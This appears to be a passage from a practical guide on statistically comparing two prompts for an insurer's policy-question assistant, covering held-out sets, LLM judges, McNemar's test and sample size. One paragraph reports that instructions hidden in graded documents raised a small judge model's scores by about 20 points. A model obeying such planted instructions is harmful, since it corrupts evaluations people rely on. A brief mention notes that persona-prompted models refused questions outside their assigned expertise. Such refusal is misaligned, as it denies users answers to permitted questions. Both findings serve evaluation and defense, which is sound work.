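The remedy is to split the items into a development set and a held-out set before anyone writes the new prompt. The team can use the development set as often as it likes to find errors and choose between drafts. It uses the held-out set only after choosing a draft, to compare that draft with the old prompt.

The network suggests using 2 to 5 items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but calls the percentages a rule of thumb. The test share seems too small for the insurer, because a quarter of 200 items is 50, which is too few to detect a difference of a few points. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If items are scarce, the team can repeatedly split them, choose a prompt on one part and score it on the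 other, as Xu and colleagues do in a more elaborate form. The result measures how well the team's way of choosing prompts works rather than how well the released prompt works.

Related items must stay on the same side of the split. If a question is in the development set and a reworded copy is in the held-out set, the team has already seen a version of the held-out question.

A held-out set also wears out. Sensible rules for the insurer would be:

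- Test one candidate per decision, and log every use. Running all 20 prompts on the held-out set would bring the inflation straight back.
- Once somebody has read the failures and edited the prompt in response, move those items to the development set and replace them with new ones.
- Add and remove items when the policies or the traffic change. Then run the old prompt on the renewed set as well, because scores from two different sets aren't comparable.
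- Repeat the comparison when the model changes. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts with significant gains for the group that had started out worst and tried them on two other models. None of the gains held up, and some became significant losses.

### Contamination

Contamination usually means that test items were in the model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Rudd and colleagues recommend using private items collected after the model's training cutoff. They also suggest checking whether the model can complete a test item from its first few words, which would be a sign that it has seen the item before.

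The insurer's questions are probably private, but its policy documents may be on its public website and therefore in the model's training data. A model that has memorized last year's wording could answer correctly without using the retrieved passage, then fail when the policy changes. Both prompts use the same model, so memorization would raise both scores and could hide a real difference between the prompts. Questions about recently changed clauses are a good check, because the memorized answer is now wrong.

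Leaks inside the application are more dangerous for the comparison because they can favor one version. A developer might paste three question-and-answer pairs into the new prompt as examples without noticing that they came from the held-out set, so the new prompt would contain some of the answers. Before the final run, the team should search the prompt and the document store for the text of every held-out item.

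## What counts as accurate, and who judges it

After the final run, the insurer's team must mark every reply from each prompt as right or wrong. Marking errors can favor one prompt, so the choice of marking method affects the comparison as much as the choice of questions.

### Four ways to mark a reply

The simplest method is exact match, in which code passes a reply only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. It suits short answers such as a policy number or a multiple-choice letter, but if the reference answer is "30 days", it fails "You have 30 days". A new prompt that made replies wordier would therefore lower the score even if the information were just as good.

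Rule checks look for particular features in a reply, as Commey's code did with citation markers. Executable checks run the output or inspect its effects. For example, SWE-bench Verified asks coding agents to fix real software bugs, then runs each project's tests to see whether the bug is gone. The insurer could similarly check whether a complaint reached the right queue. These checks can also be wrong. Li (2026) notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that the SWE-bench tests are noisy and that useless agents can receive rewards on τ-bench.

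For most policy questions, someone who understands the reply has to judge it. A claims handler can mark it against a rubric, a written list of requirements for a passing answer. For the burst pipe question, the rubric might require the reply to confirm the cover, give the 30-day deadline and add nothing false.

People are slow, though, and they disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduate-level annotators took 10.4 minutes on average to decide which of two similar answers was better. When two annotators saw the same pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time. A pass-or-fail rubric should cause less disagreement than a choice between two good answers, but the team should still have two people mark some of the same replies.

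The fourth method is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. It can mark thousands of replies in the time a person takes to mark a few. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models 600 difficult questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified answer. On average, the models judged 96.5% of the candidates correctly. This figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because for most items the verdict counted as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judge set-ups had agreed on.

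LLM judges agree with people much less when there is no right answer to check against. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* reports that GPT-5.2's verdicts matched human preferences in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. But people agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time in two older datasets that Feng and colleagues cite, so much of the disagreement may be about taste. The insurer should give its judge the right answer or the relevant policy clause, and ask it whether a reply is right, rather than which reply is better.

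### Correct and supported are different

When an application answers questions from documents, an answer can be correct even if the documents don't support it, and a supported answer can still be wrong. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, treats factual support as a separate target and warns that a scorer validated for one target may not work for another.

Suppose the current policy gives policyholders 30 days to report damage, while last year's gave them 60.

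| | Correct under the current policy | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the retrieved passage | The assistant retrieves the current policy and answers "30 days" | It retrieves last year's policy and answers "60 days" |
| Not supported | It retrieves a passage with no deadline and answers "30 days" anyway | It retrieves the same passage and answers "60 days" |

The marker splits the reply into separate claims, then scores support by looking for each claim in the retrieved passages and correctness by checking each claim against the policy that applies to the customer.

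The insurer's target metric measures correctness, because a wrong answer can make a policyholder miss a deadline even if it quotes its source faithfully. The support score helps the team find the cause of an error. If an answer is supported but wrong, the document store probably contains an outdated policy, and rewriting the prompt won't fix that. The model may be relying on memory if many answers are correct but unsupported.

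The rubric also needs a rule for replies such as "I can't find that in your policy". Such a reply is correct if the documents contain no answer, and an accuracy failure if they do. Even when it is a failure, it does less harm than a confident wrong answer and may earn some credit on a calibration metric.

### When the same question gets different answers

Marking is harder when the assistant answers a question correctly on some runs and wrongly on others. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They asked every question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, 100 times with each of four prompts. The answers varied even at a temperature of 0.

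They then counted the questions that a model got right in at least 51, at least 90 or all 100 of its attempts. The approximate results for GPT-4o were:

| Prompt | Right in 51 of 100 | Right in 90 of 100 | Right in all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an instruction about the answer's format | 47% | 36% | 30% |
| Same, without the format instruction | 46% | 30% | 22% |
| "Please answer the following question" | 45% | 31% | 24% |
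| "I order you to answer the following question" | 49% | 33% | 22% |

With the standard prompt, the model was usually right on nearly half of the questions but always right on fewer than a third. The threshold also changes how much the format instruction seems to matter. Removing the instruction barely changed the share of questions the model got right at least 51% of the time, but it cut the share it always got right from 30% to 22%.

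Meincke and colleagues also compare these scores with the 25% expected from guessing, and find that neither model did significantly better at the 100% threshold. That comparison is too harsh. Someone who picked one random answer per question and repeated it 100 times would score 25% at every threshold, but someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get even 51 of the 100 right.

Changing the threshold can reverse the ranking of two prompts with the same average accuracy. Suppose one prompt answers each question correctly 80% of the time, while another always answers the same 80% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong. At the 51% threshold, the first scores about 100% and the second 80%. At the 100% threshold, the first scores about 0% and the second still scores 80%.

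The right threshold depends on how people use the answers. Meincke and colleagues suggest 100% where no error is tolerable, 90% where human-level errors are acceptable, and 51% for systems that ask the model several times and take the majority answer. They contrast these with a common computer science standard, under which a question passes if any attempt succeeds. That standard is reasonable for code that a test can check, but a policyholder can't tell which of 100 answers is right.

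The insurer's policyholders normally ask a question once, so the best main score is the plain average over runs, which estimates the chance that a policyholder gets a right answer. The team can also report a strict threshold to find unstable questions. This requires many runs, because a question that the assistant gets right 90% of the time still has a 35% chance of being answered correctly ten times in a row.

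### Politeness, personas, threats and tips

The same experiment shows why trying a prompt on a few favorite questions is misleading. GPT-4o did 61 points better with "Please" than with "I order you" on one question, and 63 points worse on another. Over all 198 questions, its scores under the two prompts did not differ significantly at any threshold. GPT-4o-mini met the majority threshold on more questions with "Please", but showed no significant difference at the stricter thresholds.

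The largest swings are too big to be noise, because with 100 independent runs per prompt, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 20 points on the most extreme of the 198 questions. The wording did change the answers to individual questions, but it helped on some and hurt on others, and nobody could have predicted which.

Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* page describes later studies of other popular techniques:

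- Telling a model to think step by step gave modest average gains in models without built-in reasoning, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20–80% longer.
- Threatening a model or offering it a tip had no significant effect on difficult benchmarks. Individual questions again moved a lot in unpredictable directions.
- Expert personas such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy, and an expert from the wrong field sometimes made it worse.

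The persona study tested six models on nearly 200 science questions and 300 other difficult ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Telling the model to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Some models also refused to answer because the question was outside their assigned expertise, sometimes in more than 10 of 25 attempts. An insurer that tells its assistant to act as a "home insurance expert" should check whether it starts declining questions about cars.

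These studies used exam questions that the models had to answer from their own knowledge. The same techniques may work differently in an assistant that answers from policy documents. Even so, the results are a good reason to work on instructions about the task itself and not to expect gains from politeness or personas.

### Errors of model judges

LLM judges have improved a lot since researchers first described their biases, so advice from 2023 or 2024 can be out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then changed something that should not affect the verdict. They counted how many verdicts changed and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

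Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts for one of the two judges from 2024 and 21% for the other. It changed at most 6% for each of the five language models from 2026. Order therefore matters much less than it did, at least when one answer is clearly better.

Similar answers are harder to judge. Feng and colleagues had judges compare answers from the same model, which resembles the insurer's comparison of two prompts. When they reversed the order of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself on 25% of the pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 44%. These figures include random changes as well as order bias, and the models are older than those in the 2026 study. Writing one rubric per question and using it for every pair reduced contradictions by 16%. If the insurer compares replies in pairs, it should have the judge compare each pair in both orders and treat a contradiction as a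 tie.

As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 models penalized them. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, the judges often switched to the worse one. In its new prompt, the insurer asks for direct answers, so the replies will probably be shorter, and a 2026 judge might choose them for that reason alone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone also changed the choices of judges from both years.

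A judge may also prefer its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, and the order of the answers did not explain it. The size of the effect depended on the measure. One GPT judge ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones, yet had the most negative self-preference score when the measure used raw rubric points. A judge can also rank its own answers highly because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that simple comparisons mix bias with real differences in quality.

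Self-preference is less of a problem for the insurer, because the same model writes both sets of replies. A bigger danger is that the judge and the assistant make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

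Adding more judges doesn't necessarily correct one judge's errors, because they may all make the same ones. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models marked 84 items on which another judge had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected figure of about 121.

Judges also differ in leniency. For each judge, Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured what share of its errors were wrong answers it had passed. Changing the judge model moved this share by up to 56 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 29, but overall accuracy rarely changed much. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore give quite different pass rates.

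Finally, text in the reply can improperly change the judge's score. The Wharton group hid instructions in documents and ran about 40,000 grading trials. Most leading models were almost unaffected, but GPT-4o mini raised its scores by nearly 20 points on average. A team that uses a small model as its judge should test for this.

### Validating the judge on both versions

A judge can seriously distort a comparison between two prompts if it makes different errors on each prompt's replies, and a single figure for the judge's overall accuracy can't show whether this is happening. A bias that affects both prompts equally has a limited effect on the comparison.

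In Crayton's experiment, six models answered questions about made-up cities, films and scientists, and an automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer's overall F1 score, which combines missed claims and false alarms, was 0.916 out of a possible 1, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

On 300 matched cases, unsupported claims increased by 9.3 points when the user expressed certainty, by the scorer's labels. By a second model's labels, the increase was 2.3 points, which could be chance. The spread in false-alarm rates could also be partly chance, because there were only 48 replies per prompt. The reference labels came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how far either scorer was from human judgment.

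Li's study has more reliable reference labels because it checked judges against executable tests. It used three judges on 20 pairs of old and new versions of a coding agent, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the judge's errors detectably distorted the measured difference between the versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests could not confirm.

The insurer can validate its judge as follows:

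1. Draw a random sample of test questions and take both prompts' replies to each. A sample of only difficult replies is useful for finding faults, but gives the wrong error rates. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of only 0.669 on such a sample.
2. Have two people mark the replies separately, without knowing which prompt wrote them or what the judge decided. Then settle their disagreements.
3. Calculate the judge's sensitivity, the share of right replies that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong replies that it fails. Do this separately for each prompt.
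4. Compare the difference between the prompts according to the judge with the difference according to people, on the same questions.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the judge, the rubric or the assistant's prompt.

Fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that used a model as a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to an analysis cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff.

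### Correcting the pass rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true share of right replies. The judge's passes consist of right replies that it correctly passed and wrong replies that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

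Rearranging then gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to model judges and credit it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen about screening tests. The formula only makes sense if the denominator is above zero, which means the judge is more likely to pass a right reply than a wrong one.

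Suppose the insurer's judge passes 80% of the old prompt's open-ended replies and 84% of the new prompt's. These numbers are invented. If sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.80 for both prompts, the corrected rates are:

- Old prompt: (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%
- New prompt: (0.84 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.64 / 0.75 = 85.3%

The real gain is then 5.3 points, and the judge understated it.

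Now suppose the judge's specificity on the new prompt's replies is only 0.60. This could happen if the new prompt makes wrong answers sound more certain and the judge tends to pass answers that sound certain. The new prompt's true rate is then (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 80%, the same as the old prompt's. Of every 1,000 replies from either prompt, 800 are right, and the judge passes 760 of those. It also passes 40 of the old prompt's 200 wrong replies and 80 of the new prompt's, so the new prompt's 40 extra passes are all wrong answers.

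A team that validated its judge only on the old prompt would have used a specificity of 0.80 for both prompts and reported a gain of 5.3 points. The raw gain of 4 points would have been closer to the truth. Li found the same problem in real data, where reusing the old version's error rates increased the average error in the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes an extreme case. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. When both models share the same error rates, the correction divides the raw gap by the formula's denominator. The denominator here was about 0.38, which nearly tripled a gap that was already in the wrong direction. The shared rates fitted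 the weaker model's answers, but the judge could barely tell right from wrong on the better model's answers.

### How many labels the correction needs

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their uncertainty widens the final confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is computed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Lee and colleagues calculate one that includes the uncertainty in both the judge's pass rate and the human labels. Running the judge on more replies reduces only the uncertainty in the pass rate.

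Specificity is usually the least precise estimate because it depends on wrong replies, which are scarce in a good application. If people label 200 replies and 80% are right, only 40 are wrong. A specificity of 0.80 estimated from 40 replies has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates takes about 292 replies of the relevant kind per prompt. For the insurer, finding that many wrong replies would mean labeling nearly 1,500 replies from each prompt.

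Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and judge marking. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. The team starts with the human pass rate on the labeled replies, then uses the judge to adjust for how hard that sample is. Suppose people pass 78% of the 200 labeled replies, while the judge passes 82% of the same replies and 84% of the full set. The sample seems slightly harder than average, so the estimate is 78 + (84 − 82) = 80%. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight that shrinks toward zero when the judge is poor.

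The following margins use the example in which both prompts are truly right 80% of the time and the judge's specificity falls to 0.60 on the new prompt. They assume that humans label 200 randomly chosen replies per prompt, that the judge scores enough replies to make its pass rate almost exact, and that the two prompts have separate samples.

| Method | Old prompt | New prompt | Difference between them |
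|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points | ±7.8 points |
| Judge, corrected with the formula | ±4.9 | ±7.4 | ±8.9 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 | ±4.4 | ±5.8 |

For the new prompt, the corrected judge gives a less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone, even though it has marked far more replies. PPI++ gives the most precise estimate, but still couldn't reliably detect a gain of 4 or 5 points. Comparing the two prompts question by question can narrow all these margins, but it may also reduce how much the judge helps. Li found that, with 80 labeled tasks, adding a judge narrowed the interval for the difference between two versions by only 5%.

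The insurer therefore needs people to mark replies from both prompts. It could sensibly use the judge to compare early drafts, where a mistake does little harm, and save the claims handlers' time for the final comparison.

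## Telling a real difference from chance

Suppose the insurer's team runs its final comparison on 1,000 held-out questions drawn at random from the logs, and claims handlers mark every reply. The old prompt gets 80.0% right and the new prompt 82.5%. (All the insurer's figures are invented.) The team now has to work out whether the 2.5-point gain would recur on other runs and other questions.

### Running the same version twice

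An A/A test runs one version twice under the same conditions and compares the two runs as if they came from different versions. Any difference between the runs is noise, because the version is the same.

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, twice with the same command on 25,282 benchmark items. Between the runs, 1.31% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes almost cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

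Scores can vary far more between runs when a system takes many steps. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points (5.4 × √2), so a developer who ran each version once could easily see a 7-point gain even if the change had no effect.

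Some of this noise comes from the scoring, because LiveMCPBench's judge writes new scoring criteria on every run. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measured the judge's share of the noise on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by keeping the replies fixed and repeating only the scoring. The total score changed by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. An A/A test should therefore repeat the scoring as well as the replies.

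Suppose the insurer's old prompt scores 80.4% on its second run, getting 27 questions right that it missed the first time and missing 23 that it got right. If each of those 50 changes was equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 questions. About 95% of reruns should then score within 14 questions, or 1.4 points, of the first run. The new prompt's gain is larger than 1.4 points.

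The team should turn off any cache before an A/A test, because stored replies would make the two runs look identical. If the gap between their scores is much larger than the number of changed answers can explain, something probably differed between the runs, such as the model version or the document store.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a rule based on such reruns, that an effect smaller than the spread between repeats shouldn't be reported as an improvement. In one of its applications, two identical runs over 20 cases differed by 5.6 points. The rule is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough, because an A/A test uses the same questions both times and so can't measure how much the result depends on which questions are in the test.

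### Comparing the prompts question by question

Both prompts answered the same 1,000 questions, so the team can make a paired comparison:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 760 | 40 |
| Old prompt wrong | 65 | 135 |

The new prompt corrected the answers to 65 questions and introduced errors in 40 others, for a net gain of 25. Statisticians call these 105 questions discordant pairs. The other 895 don't affect the difference between the scores.

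To get a confidence interval, the team gives each question a score of +1 if the new prompt fixed it, −1 if the new prompt broke it, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.025, which is the gain of 2.5 points. The variance of these scores is the share of discordant pairs minus the square of the average:

0.105 − 0.025² = 0.1044

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the average, is √(0.1044 / 1,000), or 1.02 points. The 95% interval is 2.5 ± 1.96 × 1.02, or about 0.5 to 4.5 points.

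A team that ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two separate scores:

0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.825 × 0.175 / 1,000 = 0.000304

The standard error would then be 1.74 points and the interval about −0.9 to 5.9. Because this interval includes zero, the team would conclude from the same data that the new prompt might be no better.

The paired interval is narrower because some questions are hard for both prompts and others are easy for both. This variation in difficulty adds noise to each prompt's score but cancels out in the difference between them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. To use pairing, the team has to save the result for every question, not just the totals.

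Both intervals assume the marks are right. If a model judge did the marking, the team also needs the corrections for judge errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows a case in which a judge in "substantial agreement" with people still made a nonexistent difference appear highly significant.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether the discordant pairs split too unevenly for chance. If the two prompts were equally accurate, each discordant pair would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

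(65 − 40)² / (65 + 40) = 5.95

If the prompts were equally accurate, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A value of 5.95 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, which means that equally accurate prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.5% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that the new prompt is no better.

The exact version of the test calculates the chance that 105 fair coin tosses would split 65 to 40 or more unevenly, which is about 1.9%. Any statistics package can run the exact test, so the team may as well use it.

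The test also shows when a sample is too small to detect an improvement. If the new prompt fixes five questions and breaks none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With no breaks, it takes six fixes to get below 5%. So if the old prompt gets only four questions wrong, even a perfect new prompt can't produce a statistically significant improvement.

Sethi (2026) encountered this limit in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, a study of controllers that decide whether to replace a model's answer. One set of questions had four errors to correct, fewer than the six the test required. On a set of arithmetic problems, the whole gain across six controllers came from one question, on which identical reruns of the model had disagreed.

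The same reasoning gives p-values for the drops in Commey's document task. Llama 3's loss of three passes has a p-value of at least 0.25, and Qwen 2.5's loss of 17 has a p-value below 0.001. These bounds hold whatever mix of gains and losses produced each net drop.

### How many questions the test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. A common target is 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The required number of questions follows in three steps:

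1. With N questions, the standard error of the difference is σ / √N, where σ² is the variance of the paired scores.
2. The result is significant if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. For 80% of measured differences to clear that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean.

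The true difference therefore has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √N. Solving for N gives:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / difference²

For the insurer, N = 7.84 × 0.1044 / 0.025², or about 1,310 questions. The insurer got a significant result with only 1,000, but a test of that size has about a 69% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.5 points.

The team should choose N before the test, using the smallest gain it would care about. An earlier draft of the prompt can supply an estimate of how many questions will be discordant. If 10.5% are, the requirements are:

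| True gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 320 |
| 2.5 points | 1,310 |
| 2 points | 2,050 |
| 1 point | 8,220 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. Once the team has chosen a number, it should keep to it, because adding questions until the result becomes significant raises the rate of false alarms.

Small differences in accuracy are easier to detect when there are fewer discordant pairs, which are items that only one of the two versions answers correctly. Kübler and colleagues tested whether methods for running models more cheaply made them less accurate. They used an exact one-sided McNemar test, which tests only for a drop in accuracy. One method lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.29 percentage points on 20,282 items, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.025).

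This result was borderline. Kübler and colleagues combined the benchmarks in three ways, one of which did not reach significance here. They flagged a model if any of the three gave a p-value below 5%, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%. The difference was also easier to detect because only 4.2% of the answers changed. If exactly one of the insurer's two versions were correct on 10.5% of questions, the insurer would need over 90,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points.

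Their paper also suggests saving money by removing items that are unlikely to change. By running a model ten times and dropping the items it always got right or always got wrong, they cut a 12,032-item benchmark by over 40%. The remaining items included 2,116 of the 2,472 that changed under a heavily compressed model. The insurer should be careful with this shortcut, because a new prompt can alter answers more than compression does, and the model might now fail questions it always got right with the old prompt.

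Many published rankings use tests with too few items to reliably detect the gaps they show. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated how many items a test would need to detect each observed gap with 80% power. In 11 of 40 comparisons between models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the test had too few. These included every gap of up to 2 points and none above 5 points. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but that was too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the top ten.

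The insurer's ratio is 1,000 / 1,310, or 0.76. Its result is still significant because the ratio sets a stricter standard than the significance test. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single comparison, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. It is more useful for planning, when the team can enter a gain that matters instead of the one it observed.

Kotawala also describes a mistake that gives a team about half the sample size it needs. A sample-size calculator for two separate samples doesn't account for pairing, so a user may multiply its answer by 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. This works if the calculator's formula includes chance error in both scores. The mistake is to make the same adjustment when the formula includes error in only one.

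In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60%, the correlation is 0.30, and the test needs 1,028 items. A user whose calculator returns 736 ends up with 515 items, while one whose calculator returns 1,471 ends up with 1,030. Kotawala attributes the 736 to a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook and to the popular tools G*Power and R's pwr package, but blames the user's extra step rather than the tools. This list of sources is doubtful, because pwr's usual function for comparing two proportions returns 1,471. A team can check its own calculator with this example, or avoid the problem by using the discordant pairs directly. The mistake would give the insurer about 650 questions instead of 1,310 and cut its chance of detecting the gain to about 50%.

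Miller's sample-size formula is also for paired data, and it includes the effect of repeated runs. Under the assumptions of the paper's worked example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 727 questions. The paper gives about 969 because it subtracts too little for the correlation between the models. Miller's suggestion that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable for differences of a few points.

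### What repeated runs can and can't do

To reduce the noise from varying answers, the team could run each question several times and average the results. For a single prompt with K runs of each question, the variance of the average score is:

(between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / N

Between-item variance comes from some questions being harder than others, and within-item variance comes from the assistant giving different answers to the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the error from within-item variance, while adding questions reduces the error from both.

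An A/A test estimates the within-item variance. If the assistant gets a question right with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The estimated within-item variance is therefore half the share of questions whose result changed between runs. In the insurer's A/A test, 5% changed, so the estimate is 0.025.

The same formula applies to the difference between two prompts. If the new prompt is as variable as the old one, their within-item variances sum to 0.05. The total variance was 0.1044, which leaves 0.0544 for real variation in how much the new prompt helps or hurts on different questions.

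| Runs of each question, per prompt | Margin of error with 1,000 questions | Questions needed to detect 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.0 points | 1,310 |
| 2 | ±1.7 | 1,000 |
| 5 | ±1.6 | 810 |
| Unlimited | ±1.4 | 680 |

The second run helps much more than the fifth. Five runs of the same 1,000 questions give a margin of ±1.6 points, while one run of 5,000 different questions takes the same number of replies and gives ±0.9. A team that treated its five runs as 5,000 separate questions would wrongly report ±0.9. Repeats can still be worthwhile, because a new question needs an expert-checked answer and a repeat doesn't.

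*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. It found that prediction noise was usually the larger in paired comparisons, so averaging several runs can greatly improve a test. In the insurer's case, the two parts are about equal.

Based on the A/A test, about 50 questions would have switched between right and wrong if the team had run the old prompt again. Many of the 40 "broken" questions among the 105 discordant pairs may therefore have nothing to do with the new wording. The team should rerun those 40 a few times with both prompts before anyone edits the prompt to fix them.

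Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, unless the team wants to study the model at that setting, because the test then measures a different system. Suppose a model's chance of answering true-or-false questions correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and 100%. Its average accuracy is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, and its accuracy rises to 75%. The insurer should test at the temperature it will use with policyholders.

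### These questions or questions like them

The A/A test suggested a chance error of about 1.4 points, but the paired interval has a margin of 2.0 points. The two figures differ because they measure different things.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact items in the test, so the only uncertainty comes from variation in the system's answers. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar items, so the choice of test items adds uncertainty too.

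The new prompt's estimated advantage is 2.5 points, with an interval of about 1.1 to 3.9 for these 1,000 questions and 0.5 to 4.5 for questions like them. The insurer needs the wider interval because future policyholders will ask different questions. The narrower one would suit a fixed list, such as 50 statements that the assistant must always get right.

Whether the result generalizes also depends on how the team chose its questions. An interval can't correct for logs that leave out people who gave up on the application and phoned instead. If the team took extra questions from rare groups, it has to reweight the uncertainty as well as the scores. To do this, it multiplies the variance of each group's average difference by the square of that group's share of traffic.

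Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with generalized linear mixed models. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability p of a right answer as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system + easiness of the item

The mixed model treats the items' easiness values as draws from a bell curve, which lets it generalize to items outside the test. NIST's *New Report* applied this approach to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks and found that mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. But mixed models rely on more assumptions.

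Mixed models can also show where the variation in results comes from. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on judging whether arguments are valid. Results on the tables varied more from question to question than on the arguments, but varied less when a model answered the same question repeatedly. For the insurer, a pattern like that would suggest repairing particular questions, while inconsistent answers to the same question would point to a problem with the wording or the settings.

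For a comparison of two prompts, the simple paired interval is usually enough. A mixed model with one fixed effect for the new prompt assumes that the prompt helps equally on every question, on the log scale. The insurer's results contradict this, since the new prompt corrected some answers and introduced errors in others. The model would need an extra term to let the effect vary between questions, which requires repeated runs and more statistical skill. A mixed model is more worthwhile when the team has several prompts, repeated runs and groups of related questions to analyze together.

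### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the team had written five questions about each of 200 policy documents. If the model misreads a document when using the new prompt, it may get all five questions about it wrong, so they provide less information than five unrelated questions.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large this effect can be, using math problems generated from templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The usual formula, which ignores the grouping, gave an interval of about the same width both times. With ten templates, its 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

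The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

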